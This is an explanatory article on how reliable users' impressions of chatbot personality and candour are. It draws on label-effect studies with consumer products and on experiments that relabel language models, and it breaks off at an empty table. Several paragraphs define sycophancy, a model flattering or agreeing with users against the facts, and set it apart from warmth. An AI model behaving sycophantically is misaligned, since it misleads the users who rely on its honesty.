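# How reliable are users' impressions of differences in model personality and candour?

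## What goes into an impression of a model

People who use AI chatbots often describe one model as warmer, blunter or more honest than another, or complain that a model changed after an update. Companies act on such remarks. In December 2025, after months of debate about ChatGPT's personality, OpenAI gave users controls over the chatbot's warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, according to Business Today's *OpenAI lets users fine-tune ChatGPT’s enthusiasm and tone* (2025). Many of these impressions come from vibe-testing, which means informally trying one's own prompts on a model and reading the answers. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues surveyed the practice in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026). Such impressions may well be right, but they may also depend more on the model's name on the screen, the question the user asked, or luck than on how the model behaves.

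### What a user meets in a chatbot

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue any text it is given. Users interact with the model only as part of the chatbot.

People using the same product may be talking to different models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ordinary chats on most paid plans have run on GPT-6 Sol since early October 2026, while free accounts get GPT-6 Luna. Two users who disagree about whether ChatGPT is long-winded may therefore each be right about the model they used.

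The company also inserts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions to the model, before the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's chatbot Claude receives one at the start of every conversation in its apps, and Anthropic revises it from time to time. The revisions do not apply to the API, which programmers use to send text to the model directly, so the same Claude may behave differently in the app and in a programmer's test. Anthropic publishes one version of the prompt for its current models, but some chats, including all those with web search on, use unpublished versions.

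What a chatbot has stored about the user can also affect its answers. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, saved notes, files and connected e-mail. The app sometimes lists its sources below an answer, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the list may not show everything that shaped the response. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers in a pair, one with personal notes about the participant and one without. Under ordinary instructions for using the notes, participants preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the answer without it in 41.9%, and found the two about the same in 19.4%. The researchers had picked pairs with large differences, so everyday questions would presumably produce more ties. Still, a person could easily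 have taken the answers in those pairs for the work of two different models.

Chance also affects the impression, because a language model can give two different answers to the same question. It writes in small fragments, drawing each one at random according to probabilities it computes. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw may stray from the most probable fragment. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where in principle the model always picks the most probable fragment. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites tests at this setting in which accuracy varied between runs, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

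All of this reaches the user through one window, with one name on it.

### Personality, candour and sycophancy

The personality of a model is its stable tendencies in how it talks, such as warmth, formality or humour, that show across many prompts. OpenAI similarly defines a ChatGPT personality as a style and tone on its help page. It offers presets such as Friendly, Cynical and Candid, and says that switching between them does not change what ChatGPT can do. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026), it refers to patterns in a model's answers to personality questionnaires and does not imply that the model has traits in the human sense. However, Anandkumar and Alvarez (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found that the traits models reported of themselves did not reliably predict their behaviour in other tasks, so learning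 a model's personality requires looking at what it does.

Candour is a different matter. A candid model tells users what is true and relevant when it is unwelcome, which includes disagreeing with them and admitting ignorance. Suppose a user writes, "I haven't run since school. Can I be ready for a marathon in three weeks?" and gets one of these replies:

- "What a lovely goal! Three weeks is too short to train for a marathon safely, though, so how about one next year, starting with some short runs this week?"
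- "No. Three weeks is too short to train for a marathon safely. Enter one next year and start with short runs this week."

The replies differ in tone but not in candour, since both deliver the bad news and the same advice. Now take another pair:

- "No. Three weeks is too short. Wait until next year."
- "Yes. Three weeks is plenty. Enter today."

Both replies here are equally curt, but only one is candid. A reader who takes bluntness for honesty could easily rate them as equally honest. OpenAI's sample answers for its presets show how much tone can change while the substance stays the same. When a user wonders whether they are overthinking an unanswered message, the Friendly and Candid versions both begin with "Probably".

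The curt "Yes" might be a plain mistake, or it might be sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the facts do not warrant it. To separate the two, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts only cases in which the model answers correctly when the question is neutral. If the model answers "several months" when asked neutrally how long a beginner needs to train for a marathon, but agrees with this hopeful runner that three weeks is enough, ignorance is no longer a good explanation.

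Most of the dictionary definitions of sycophancy that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects describe a flatterer who wants something in return. For a model, it is enough to look at behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts affirming the user as sycophantic when it displaces independent judgement or a correction that the user needed. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not meet that definition, so the reply that opens with "What a lovely goal!" is not sycophantic. Groundless praise is sycophantic even if the reply contains no false statement of fact. A model can also lack candour without being sycophantic, for example by hiding its ignorance behind a confident answer.

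It is less clear whether users draw these lines in the same places. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticise research on sycophancy for not evaluating how people perceive it. Some indirect evidence suggests that tone is easier to judge than candour. When people in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar pairs of answers were, they agreed with one another more closely about form (a rank correlation of 0.69) than about meaning (0.45). They were rating similarity, not honesty, but because impressions of candour depend on meaning, one would expect them to be less reliable than impressions of tone.

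### Three claims in one remark

"The new version is colder, and I want the old one back" contains three claims, and users tend to run them together.

One claim in a user's impression is that two models differ. A discrimination test checks this by hiding the models' names and seeing whether people can still tell their answers apart. The test doesn't show where the difference comes from.

Showing that the model caused a difference is harder than showing that the difference exists. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it also changed the system prompt in the Claude app, as the programmer Willison (2026) showed by comparing the published versions. A user who noticed a new manner that week could have been right about it and still had no way of knowing whether it came from the new model or the new instructions.

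A user's preference for one model reflects the user as much as the model. A person can prefer one of two models because they like the company that makes it, even if they could never tell the models' answers apart, so a preference does not prove a difference in behaviour. People can also tell two models apart and be content with either, and evidence of a difference does not show which model anyone ought to like.

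### The parts of a reported difference

Suppose that a user marks two models out of ten for warmth and reports a gap of three points. A working formula for that gap is:

*reported difference = real behavioural difference + label effect + order effect + prompt effect + sampling variation + the rater's own noise*

The real behavioural difference is the gap that judges would still find over many prompts and repeated answers if they did not know which model was which. The label effect is the change in a judgement when the same model is given a different name or description. The order effect is the change caused by the order or position in which the user sees the answers. The prompt effect arises when the models receive different questions, wording or background, or when the chosen questions happen to suit one of them. Sampling variation is the difference between one model's answers to the same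 prompt on repeated runs. Rater noise arises because the same person may judge the same two answers differently on another day.

People can be very inconsistent when they judge the same pair twice. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged 75 of the same pairs again after three days. They chose the same side 68% of the time, and only 58.6% of the time where their first preference had been slight. Chance would give 50%. The sample is small, and other kinds of judgement look steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, every repeated rating of similarity fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale, though that is a more forgiving test than picking the same side.

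Chance in which questions are asked is easy to confuse with chance in how a model answers them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two by splitting the total variance of a model's scores into the variance between questions and the variance between repeated answers to one question. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness in their answers, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. A fresh set of 100 equally good questions would typically move a score by about five, so the gap of two is no evidence that either model is better. The choice of questions has a much larger effect when a user judges models on half a dozen favourite prompts.

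The three-point difference in warmth might be entirely real, with everything else cancelling out. Equally, the real difference might be zero, with the label adding 1.5 points, the order 0.5, the prompts 1 and a lucky draw 0.5, and the user's mood subtracting 0.5. A single report is not enough to distinguish these cases.

Repeating a comparison reduces only some of these terms. Sampling variation and the rater's noise vary in direction, so they shrink in the average. The order effect cancels if each model goes first half the time. Varying the prompts reduces the influence of which questions were asked, but not of a saved instruction that only one model receives. The label effect pushes the same way every time, so a hundred comparisons with the names visible will only give a more precise measure of a total that still includes it. The remedy is blinding, which means hiding from the judges which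 model is which. A double-blind test also hides it from the people running the test.

Simple addition is only an approximation. The formula's closest published counterpart is Messing's model of error in automated evaluation, where one language model (the "LLM judge") scores the answers of others. Messing also adds up contributions from the question, the prompt's wording, the temperature, the model and the repetition, but includes interaction terms for cases in which one influence depends on another. These terms can be sizeable. In an analysis of safety ratings, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements between judges over particular answers accounted for another 16.7%.

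The way a model is described to users can affect how they prompt it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six models each, after a landing page that described the model accurately, as stronger than it was or as weaker than it was. In one open-ended task, people made up funny phrases to fit sets of initials. Those with an oversold model sent more, shorter messages and submitted phrases close to the model's own wording. Those with an undersold model wrote longer messages, collaborated more and changed more of what the model gave them. The effect was much weaker on the two earlier tasks. Because everyone did the tasks in the same order, it is unclear whether the open-ended task or the time already spent made the difference.

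So a name can change what people type, which changes what the model writes back. Part of the label effect then works through the prompts, and the two terms no longer have separate sizes that can be added. Hiding the names during rating is therefore too late if the user saw them while writing the prompts. Blinding also fails if users can recognise the model from its output, as Morabito and colleagues point out.

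### Reliability and validity

An impression is reliable if the same user would report it again under the same conditions, and valid if it is true of the model. People often offer reliability as proof of validity ("I've noticed it every single time"), but a reliable impression can still be false.

A user might choose the Candid preset in ChatGPT and forget about it. If they put the same questions to ChatGPT and Claude every week for months, and ChatGPT is blunter every time, their impression is highly reliable in the sense that it is consistent. But if the difference disappears when they return the preset to Default, they were right only that ChatGPT is blunter as they had set it up, and would be wrong to conclude that the model behind it is blunter than Claude. They could discover that mistake in an afternoon by changing the setting, but not through another year of weekly comparisons or a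 second opinion from a colleague with the same setting.

A very unreliable impression, however, is unlikely to be valid. If a user's verdict on the same two answers flips from one day to the next, it cannot reflect anything stable about the models. Messing treats reliability as something that can be estimated from repeated ratings alone, and validity as something that needs outside evidence, such as answers already known to be correct.

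As *Position* (2025), a paper on the evaluation of generative AI, argues, a measure that is valid in one context may not be valid in another. One has to check its validity in each new context. A programmer who has correctly found that a model is candid about faulty code does not yet know whether it will be candid about a business plan.

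## How brand names and expectations change judgements of consumer products

Psychologists and market researchers studied the label effect long before there were chatbots. Products such as beer are easier to test than language models, which can answer the same question differently each time. A researcher can pour two glasses from one bottle, give them different names and ask which tastes better. In an identical pair like this, both options come from the same product, so any consistent preference must come from something else, such as the name, the order of tasting or the position of the glasses.

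### Beer and cola

Money (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which Ralph Allison and Kenneth Uhl sent five popular lagers to a few hundred volunteers, who drank them at home within a week and rated them. For one round, the researchers soaked the labels off the bottles and scrubbed the caps. In that round, people generally did not seem to taste a difference between the brands, but their ratings changed when they could see the names. Allison and Uhl concluded that the differences people perceived came mainly from marketing.

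Uhl later qualified that conclusion. In *Allison and Uhl Revisited*, Uhl and Mauser (1979) explain that the five original brands were very alike because the researchers had picked the main competitors of a sponsor's beer. Uhl and Mauser therefore tested 240 students using nine beers covering the range sold in British Columbia. Each student tasted three pairs labelled with brand names and three labelled with code numbers, and said which beer in each pair they preferred and which was stronger, smoother, more bitter and so on.

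Seeing the brand names made no significant difference to which beer the students preferred, but it did change four of the eight taste judgements: strength, lightness, heaviness of body and how filling the beer was. Olympia, an American brand, seemed lighter to students who could see its name, which fits a common claim in Canada that American beer is light. So a label may shift only the qualities for which the brand has a reputation, without making the product seem better or worse overall.

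Uhl and Mauser's finding on preference is weaker than it sounds. They ran so many tests that they counted only results at the 1% level as significant, and the effect of the names on preference came close to that threshold. All participants also did the labelled and unlabelled rounds in the same order, so the effect of the names can't be separated from the effects of practice and of drinking up to twelve ounces of beer. *Probably not the best lager in the world* reports a more recent experiment in which young drinkers evaluated three beers blind and then with the bottles in view. Seeing the brands did change their evaluations.

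Coke and Pepsi are nearly the same in content, yet many people have a firm favourite. In 2004 Samuel McClure and colleagues at Baylor College of Medicine gave both to 67 volunteers, who chose the two equally often when they tasted blind. Their results suggested that knowing the brand biased people's preferences, according to Live Science's *Cola Wars Fought in the Brain*.

Even a meaningless label can affect which product people prefer. In 1983 Woolfolk, Castellan and Brooks asked 60 people to compare two cups marked L and S. Both held the same cola, Coke for some people and Pepsi for others, and people overwhelmingly preferred cup S. Psychological Review's *The taste test and confounding variables* adds a possible explanation from a lecturer who had asked psychology students for nearly ten years which of the two letters they liked better. Every year more than 70% said S. The lecturer warns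 that this was a haphazard sample, but these findings still give anyone who hides two models behind letters a reason to swap the letters for half the judges.

### Wine prices and old violins

Price can also change how people judge a product. In 2008, Hilke Plassmann and colleagues had people taste wine in a brain scanner. The tasters thought they were getting five different wines, but some were the same wine presented at two prices, such as $5 and $45. They rated a wine higher when they thought it was more expensive, and the scans showed more activity in frontal areas of the brain that researchers associate with pleasure.

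The scans are some evidence that the tasters were not just pretending, though activity in a brain area associated with pleasure is only an indirect sign of what someone enjoys. In *How context alters value*, Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017) scanned people who tasted identical wines at different prices. They again found that brain areas involved in valuing things contributed to the effect of price on reported pleasantness. Plassmann worked on both experiments, so the second is not an independent replication.

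Goldstein (2020), in *Half-Blind Tasting*, measured how a wine's label and price affect which bottle people choose, without lying to tasters about the price. Fifty-three economics students and professors at Berkeley each compared two bottles of the same wine, one in view with its label and real price and the other in a paper bag. If the label and price had no effect, about half of the tasters should have chosen each bottle.

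In one experiment, 53 people tasted the same wine twice, once from a bottle they could see and once from a hidden one. Of the 35 who tasted a $5 wine, only 26% preferred the visible bottle. Of the 18 who tasted a $50 wine, 59% did, which is too close to half to mean much in so small a group. The amounts people said they would pay gave a clearer result. On average, they would pay $4.78 more for the visible $50 bottle than for the hidden one, and $2.19 less for the visible $5 bottle. Each visible bottle had both a price tag and a label, so the experiment does not show which of them mattered. People also had to choose between the two, so some may have picked one without noticing any difference. Still, none of the 53 asked whether the wines were the same.

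*A rose by any other name* (Bar-Hillel, Maharshak and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2008 study by Goldstein and colleagues that used a large sample of blind tastings. People who did not know the price enjoyed expensive wines slightly less on average than cheap ones. For ordinary drinkers, the extra pleasure from an expensive wine therefore seems to depend on knowing that it is expensive.

Claudia Fritz and colleagues asked 21 experienced violinists to compare three new violins with three by Stradivari and Guarneri del Gesù, the most admired of the old Italian makers. The old violins were worth about a hundred times as much as the new ones. Neither the players nor the people running the test knew which was which. The players' favourite was a new violin, their least favourite was a Stradivari, and most could not tell whether the one they liked best was old or new.

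This is weaker evidence of a label effect than the wine experiments, because nobody played the same violin under two names. It shows that the old violins' reputation did not hold up in blind tests, at least for these six instruments. Whether audiences can hear a difference is less settled. *Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* reports that blind listeners favoured Stradivari when they could switch freely between recordings, but not at live performances. The paper questions the live tests because listeners may forget one violin before they hear the next and the loudness may not match.

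### Changed experience or changed report

Someone who praises a $45 wine may enjoy it more, or may only want to seem discerning. In *Try it, you'll like it*, Lee, Frederick and Ariely (2006) varied when people learned an unappetising fact, to try to distinguish a change in what people experienced from a change in what they reported.

Customers at a pub tasted two beers and said which they preferred. One was Budweiser or Sam Adams, and the other, "MIT brew", was the same beer with a few drops of balsamic vinegar. One group never learned about the vinegar, another learned about it before tasting, and a third learned about it after tasting but before stating a preference.

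The people who learned about the vinegar before tasting the beer and those who learned afterwards had the same information when they answered. If they were merely embarrassed to admit that they liked beer with vinegar, or treated the vinegar as another reason to mark the beer down, both groups should have turned against it equally. But if knowing about the vinegar changed how the beer tasted, it could affect only people who were told before they drank.

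About 60% of the drinkers who never learned about the vinegar preferred MIT brew, the beer that contained it, to the ordinary beer. Far fewer did if they heard about the vinegar before tasting. If they heard afterwards, their preferences moved only slightly towards the ordinary beer, a shift that the Association for Psychological Science's *strange brew* describes as not significant. Knowing about the vinegar therefore seems to have put people off mainly while they were drinking.

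That does not quite prove the beer tasted different to them. Williams (2007), in *The Effects of Expectations on Perception*, points out that people who dread a taste may swallow quickly to avoid it. They would then have paid less attention to the flavour, which is not the same as experiencing it differently.

Williams also objects to the beers' names. All three groups heard the names "MIT brew" and "Budweiser" or "Sam Adams" before they drank. Some customers complained that Budweiser did not deserve to be called beer, so a mysterious MIT brew may have sounded attractive by comparison, but less so to anyone who already knew about the vinegar. So part of the difference between the groups could come from a pleasant expectation that only some groups had while drinking.

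The third group is also hard to run properly. When Williams piloted a similar experiment, many people blurted out their preference before hearing the crucial fact. If some of the pub's customers had silently made up their minds before learning about the vinegar, the news would have come too late to change even an insincere answer.

Williams then ran a modified version at a free lemonade stand in Massachusetts, with a final sample of 75 people. They compared ordinary lemonade with a slightly diluted one, and the experimenter called both "samples of lemonade". Half of those who never learned about the water chose the diluted version, as did 53.8% of those who learned before tasting and 60% of those who learned afterwards. None of the differences was significant.

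This study failed to repeat the beer result, but it is only weak evidence against it. With about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of 20 percentage points. Extra water is also less plainly bad than vinegar. Williams suggests that a jogger who stops for a drink on a hot day may look forward to the weaker lemonade. If the same news attracts some people and repels others, individual judgements can change without changing the average.

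Bar-Hillel and colleagues studied a similar question with readers of poetry, who are closer to chatbot users because they also judge text. They first asked 281 Israeli students to rate poems out of 100. Some of the poems were by famous Israeli poets, and the rest were imitations that the researchers had written in 10 to 15 minutes each. Poems averaged 76 with a famous name attached and 70 with an invented name. Real and imitation poems both averaged 73.

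They then tested whether readers deliberately add points for a famous name, using one real poem by Yehuda Amichai, perhaps Israel's favourite poet. Readers who did not know the author gave it 54, and readers who did gave it 63. Another group rated it without the name, at 47 on average. After learning who wrote it, this group guessed that readers who had known from the start would give it 80.

Readers guessed that the effect was 33 points, when it was really about nine. If they had knowingly added a bonus, they should have had a better idea of its size. People who had not read the poem guessed 30. Bar-Hillel and colleagues conclude that the guesses came from a general theory about famous names, and that the real effect happens without readers noticing it. Another explanation is that people may think others are bigger snobs than they are. The researchers checked that readers guess well about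 others who had the same information, but that does not show that they can guess well about people with different information.

Still, the result suggests that people can't reliably correct for a label by introspection. A user who takes a point off their rating because they think they're biased towards the company has no good way of knowing whether that is too much or too little.

### Assimilation, contrast and ambiguity

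Most of these results are examples of assimilation, in which a judgement moves towards what the person expected. One explanation is the affective expectation model of the psychologists Wilson and Klaaren, in which people who expect to like or dislike something may rely on that expectation instead of paying close attention. Someone who has heard that a film is awful may not watch closely enough to notice that it is decent, but is more likely to notice if it is obviously good.

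Noticing a large mismatch can also push a judgement away from what the person expected, which psychologists call contrast. Someone who expects the funniest film of the year and gets a mildly amusing one may like it less than if they had expected nothing. The cola, wine and poetry experiments found assimilation, but none of them gradually widened the gap between expectation and experience to find where assimilation gives way to contrast. Contrast makes label effects harder to predict, because a model with a reputation for warmth may get credit for an ordinary reply yet seem especially cold when it is plainly curt. If a label pulls some users' judgements towards it and pushes others' away, the average effect could be near zero even when the effects on individuals are large.

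Expectations matter most when the evidence is ambiguous, as Stephen Hoch and Young-Won Ha found in research on advertising in 1986. Shoppers can look at a shirt for a long time without being sure how good it is, so an advertisement can influence their judgement. In the experiment, people who had first read that one store's shirts were of very high quality spent more time examining the shirts, which counts against the idea that expectations work by making people lazy. Hoch and Ha thought that the participants were testing the claim against the shirts. When the evidence is unclear, even a careful check may seem to confirm what someone already believes.

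Experience with a product may make its actual qualities easier to judge. Kühn and Gallinat (2013), in *Does Taste Matter?*, gave people the same cola mixture after showing them different brand names. A strong brand produced more activity than a weak one in a part of the brain involved in reward, and the difference was larger in people who rarely drank cola. But expertise does not reliably protect people from the influence of names. In the poetry experiment, famous names swayed students with a background in literature as much as everyone else.

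Much of the evidence in a conversation is ambiguous. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about a rash with "I'd ask a doctor to look at that." A user who thinks the model is caring may read this as concern, while one who thinks it is evasive may read it as avoiding the question, even though both understand the words correctly. Users can reread a written answer, unlike a drinker who has swallowed a sip, but this may not prevent the effect. The names changed ratings of the poems even though those could be reread too.

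If Hoch and Ha's finding carries over to chatbots, labels should have little influence on whether users think a reply is long or contains emoji, which they can see for themselves. Labels should have more influence on judgements of warmth. Their influence on judgements of candour may depend on what the user knows. A programmer who has already found a bug in the model's code can see whether the model admits it, but a user who asks about an unfamiliar illness can't check the answer this way and may rely on the model's reputation for honesty.

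A name can also be evidence. Bar-Hillel and colleagues give the example of a paper that is hard to follow, either because it is deep or because it is confused. Knowing who wrote it could help a reader decide which. Similarly, a user who knows from experience that a model tends to bluff has good reason to distrust its next confident answer. But the user cannot count that distrust as new evidence that the model bluffs, because it came partly from the name.

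### The Mojave Experiment

In 2008 Microsoft based an advertising campaign on relabelling Windows Vista, an operating system with a bad reputation. The company asked people who had not used Vista to rate it from 0 to 10 on what they had heard. A Microsoft assistant then showed them Vista under the name "Mojave", presented as a new version of Windows, and they rated that too. People who had been negative about Vista liked Mojave, many said they meant to use or buy it, and they were astonished to learn that it was Vista. The advertisements implied that people disliked Vista mostly out of prejudice.

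This resembles the wine experiments, but it lacks a control group who saw the same demonstration under the name Vista. People rated Vista from hearsay and then rated Mojave after a demonstration, so more than the name changed between the two ratings. Suppose people gave Vista 4 before the demonstration and Mojave 8 after it. If a control group had given Vista 7 after the same demonstration, the name would account for only one point of the rise and the demonstration for the other three.

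The demonstration also favoured Vista. Critics pointed out that Microsoft had set up the computers in advance, so nobody had to install programs or drivers, which were the usual source of trouble with Vista. Someone could sincerely enjoy half an hour with Mojave and still hate Vista after using it for a month. Microsoft also had an interest in the result and chose which reactions to broadcast. The campaign shows that people can praise a product they had just dismissed, but it can't be used to estimate how much of the change came from the name.

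Enthusiasm after such a reveal may not last either. Chicago Booth Review's *If you give people objective product information, will they switch?* describes blind tastings of ice cream, yogurt and cookies in a grocery chain. Beforehand, 44% of shoppers expected to choose the store's own brand over the famous one. In the tasting, 72% did, and 84% said they would buy it on their next trip. Loyalty-card records showed that store-brand purchases rose by 16 percentage points the following week, but six months later the increase had shrunk to two points.

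## How the name and description of a model change users' ratings

Chatbots are easy to relabel, so researchers can describe one model on the screen, connect the chat window to another, and see whether the description changes users' ratings.

### The AI placebo effect

Early experiments of this kind tested for the AI placebo effect, in which people benefit from merely believing that an AI is helping them. In 2022 Thomas Kosch and colleagues falsely told people that the system supporting them in a word puzzle adapted to them. According to *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), participants rated their own performance more highly before and after the task but did not do better. Agnes Kloft and colleagues reported in 2023 that people expected to do well with a sham AI even after hearing a negative description of it.

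In the same year, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues told some people that a chatbot was caring and others that it was manipulative. The descriptions changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective people found it.

A description can raise users' expectations of a system without changing their ratings after they use it. Von Felten and colleagues had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In one round the students wrongly believed that an AI was correcting their hand movements, and in another that it was also reading their heart rate and sweat through a sensor. They expected to do better with both sham systems than with the plain mouse, but their speed, accuracy, and ratings of workload and usability did not change significantly. With only 28 people, the experiment could have missed a small effect. Users can also see immediately when they miss a target, whereas a chatbot's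 answers are often harder to judge.

### One model under another's name

Morabito and colleagues found that a model's description can change how people prompt it. They also asked their 162 participants to rate the model before and after using it. Each participant got a weak, middling or strong model from either the GPT family (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5) or the Claude family. The landing page could name any of the family's three models, whichever one the participant got. It also gave the named model's release year and its scores for reasoning, speed and creativity next to those of the other two.

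Every real model therefore appeared under every name in its family. Counting both families together, each combination had 18 people:

| Real model | Shown as the weakest | Shown as the middle one | Shown as the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | Accurate | Oversold | Oversold |
| Middle | Undersold | Accurate | Oversold |
| Strongest | Undersold | Undersold | Accurate |

Nobody used a Claude model under a GPT name or the reverse, so the experiment tests the effect of version names and capability scores but not of brand names.

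Before anyone had used the model, the oversold group rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the undersold group rated it 4.79, a gap of 0.66 standard deviations (*d* = 0.66). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the oversold group would rate it higher than a random member of the undersold group about 68% of the time. The gap in expected usefulness and ease of use was smaller, with averages of 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5 (*d* = 0.43).

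Underselling the model affected users' ratings more than overselling it. People given an accurate description rated the model's intelligence at 5.33, well above the undersold group's rating but not significantly different from the oversold group's. There was no detectable difference between how frequent chatbot users and other people reacted to the descriptions.

Users can reasonably expect more from GPT-5 than from GPT-3.5, so the ratings they give before trying the models are not evidence of bias. Those ratings mostly show that users read and believed the information on the page.

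The paper's description of the procedure is probably wrong about when participants gave these first ratings. It puts the questionnaires before the landing page, in which case the page could not have caused the gap. But random assignment alone would produce such a large gap in perceived intelligence only about one time in a thousand, and the rest of the paper attributes the gap to the page.

### Whether the gap survives use

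After three tasks with the model, the undersold group rated it higher than they had at the start, and the oversold group rated it lower. People given an accurate description also lowered their ratings slightly. Morabito and colleagues write that the gap between the oversold and undersold groups "did not fully close", and conclude that the description still affects users' ratings after they have used the model.

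Their published results do not establish this. They compare the groups' ratings directly only before use, and they pool all the groups when they show the distribution of ratings after use. Their evidence is about how much ratings changed. Among people with equally strong models, the more the page had oversold the model, the more ratings fell, and the more it had undersold the model, the more ratings rose.

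That would also happen if the label effect disappeared completely. If both groups ended with an average intelligence rating of 5.1, for example, the oversold group's average would have fallen by 0.36 points and the undersold group's would have risen by 0.31.

Comparing the oversold and undersold groups after use would not settle the matter either, because the groups used different mixes of models. In this design, nobody could oversell the strongest model or undersell the weakest, so two thirds of the oversold group had the weakest model in the family and two thirds of the undersold group had the strongest.

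For example, suppose the descriptions had no lasting influence and users rated the three models 4.5, 5 and 5.5 on quality alone. The oversold group would then average 4.67 and the undersold group 5.33. If the two groups tied instead, the label effect would still be present, offsetting the oversold group's weaker models, even though it would seem to have disappeared.

Only the middle models appeared in both groups. They were oversold to 18 people and undersold to another 18, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. Sorting all 162 people by the name they saw would be better. Each column of the table contains 54 people and the same mix of real models, so a difference between the columns after use would have to come from the landing page or from chance. The experiment can therefore answer the question, but the paper does not report this comparison. The experiment also covers only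 a single session, so it cannot show what happens after weeks of use.

### Why people changed their minds

Morabito and colleagues also looked at what predicted the change in each person's ratings. GPT-5 scored the work that people produced with their model, and people with stronger models produced better work, whichever landing page they had seen. But the quality of the work was almost unrelated to the change in their ratings of the model's usefulness (a correlation of −0.01) and intelligence (0.11). The changes in ratings correlated much more strongly with whether people felt that the model had met their expectations (0.47 for usefulness and 0.50 for intelligence) and with the change in their confidence about doing the tasks with the model (0.47 and 0.36).

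Quality could still have a large effect on what users think despite this result, because someone who expects an excellent model and gets one has no reason to change their rating. To find out whether people rate the description or the model itself, one would have to check whether quality predicts their final ratings rather than the change in their ratings.

The quality scores were also noisy. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the average human rating for the image-recreation task, but only 0.17 for the job application and 0.16 for the funny phrases. Human raters did not agree much with one another on the two writing tasks either. Such noise makes any real relationship look weaker.

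The strongest predictor measures something similar to the outcome. People who have just said that a model fell short of their expectations will probably also rate it lower than they did at the start. Morabito and colleagues reply that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales. That makes the correlation more informative, but both answers may still express the same disappointment.

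The descriptions significantly affected this disappointment in only one of the three tasks, the funny phrases. On a scale from 1 (the model fell short of expectations) to 3 (it exceeded them), the undersold group averaged 2.37 on that task and the oversold group 2.06.

A similar disappointment could explain some complaints about updates. If a company announces a major improvement and the new model is only slightly better than the old one, users may feel let down and say the model has got worse. Their complaints would then reflect the announcement as well as the model.

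### Five stars or three

In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) asked 365 people in the UK to choose between two versions of an invented model called GREGALE, and measured their satisfaction after use. Both versions were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, but one was shown with five stars for performance and the other with three. For 173 of the participants, the screen also showed an energy grade, which was a poor F for the five-star version and a good B for the three-star one.

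Only 4.7% of people who saw just the stars chose the three-star version, compared with 39.3% of those who also saw the energy grades. Among those who saw both, people who chose three stars were less satisfied afterwards than people who chose five (median 5.33 against 6.00) and rated the quality of the answers slightly lower. A random person who chose five stars would be more satisfied than a random person who chose three about 63% of the time, counting ties as half.

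Klesel and Messer describe this as a placebo effect, but people chose their own version, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Someone who gives up two stars for a better energy grade may be more critical of AI in general, or uneasy about using it, and so less satisfied with any chatbot. The researchers compared only people who had seen the energy grades, so everyone in the comparison faced the same choice, but this does not rule out earlier differences between those who chose differently.

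But who saw the energy grades was random, which allows a fairer test. If choosing a three-star model makes people less satisfied, the group that saw the grades should be slightly less satisfied on average, because about 35 percentage points more of its members chose one. That difference would be only about a third as large as the effect on each person, though, and an F for energy might also make some people enjoy the five-star version less. A simpler test would be to assign the stars at random.

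The two groups did not differ significantly in the number or length of their prompts, although the experiment had little power to detect such differences. If the stars did lower satisfaction, they probably did so more by changing how people read the answers than by changing what they asked.

### An American or a Chinese chatbot

A description can also include who made the model. In Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), *The persuasive power of large language models*, 403 American adults debated with a chatbot that the researchers introduced either as DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both names were invented, and both chatbots ran on GPT-4o. Participants debated either government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid, and the chatbot always argued against their view.

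Before the conversation, people who expected a Chinese model had less "human-like trust" in it (trust in its good intentions and integrity) than people who expected an American model had in theirs. The difference was small (*d* = 0.26). A random person expecting an American model would report more of this trust than a random person expecting a Chinese one about 57% of the time. Trust in the model's competence was practically the same in both groups, perhaps partly because the introductions praised both models as state of the art.

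The label had no detectable effect on the debate itself. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' average agreement with the chatbot's side rose from about 25 to 36, and the chatbot's nationality label did not significantly affect the rise. Liu and colleagues could rule out an effect on persuasion larger than 0.28 standard deviations. They also found no difference in how often participants conceded a point or argued back in what they wrote.

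Afterwards, participants rated how objective the chatbot had been, for example whether it was unbiased. The two groups did not differ significantly here either, although the data did not quite rule out a small difference. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring impressions of candour after a conversation. The chatbot had been instructed to disagree with every participant, whatever the facts. A candid model would sometimes disagree too, but not on that basis, so a high rating for objectivity would not have been a correct judgement of this chatbot's candour.

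Liu and colleagues did not measure human-like trust again after the debate, so it is unclear whether the initial suspicion lasted. But the results show that people can distrust a model's motives and still find its arguments as convincing as other people do. How much users follow a model's advice is therefore a poor guide to how honest they think it is.

### Which judgements labels affect

The experiments with a common set-up, in which a label changed but the underlying system did not, measured quite different things:

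| Experiment | What people believed | What differed | What did not detectably differ |
|---|---|---|---|
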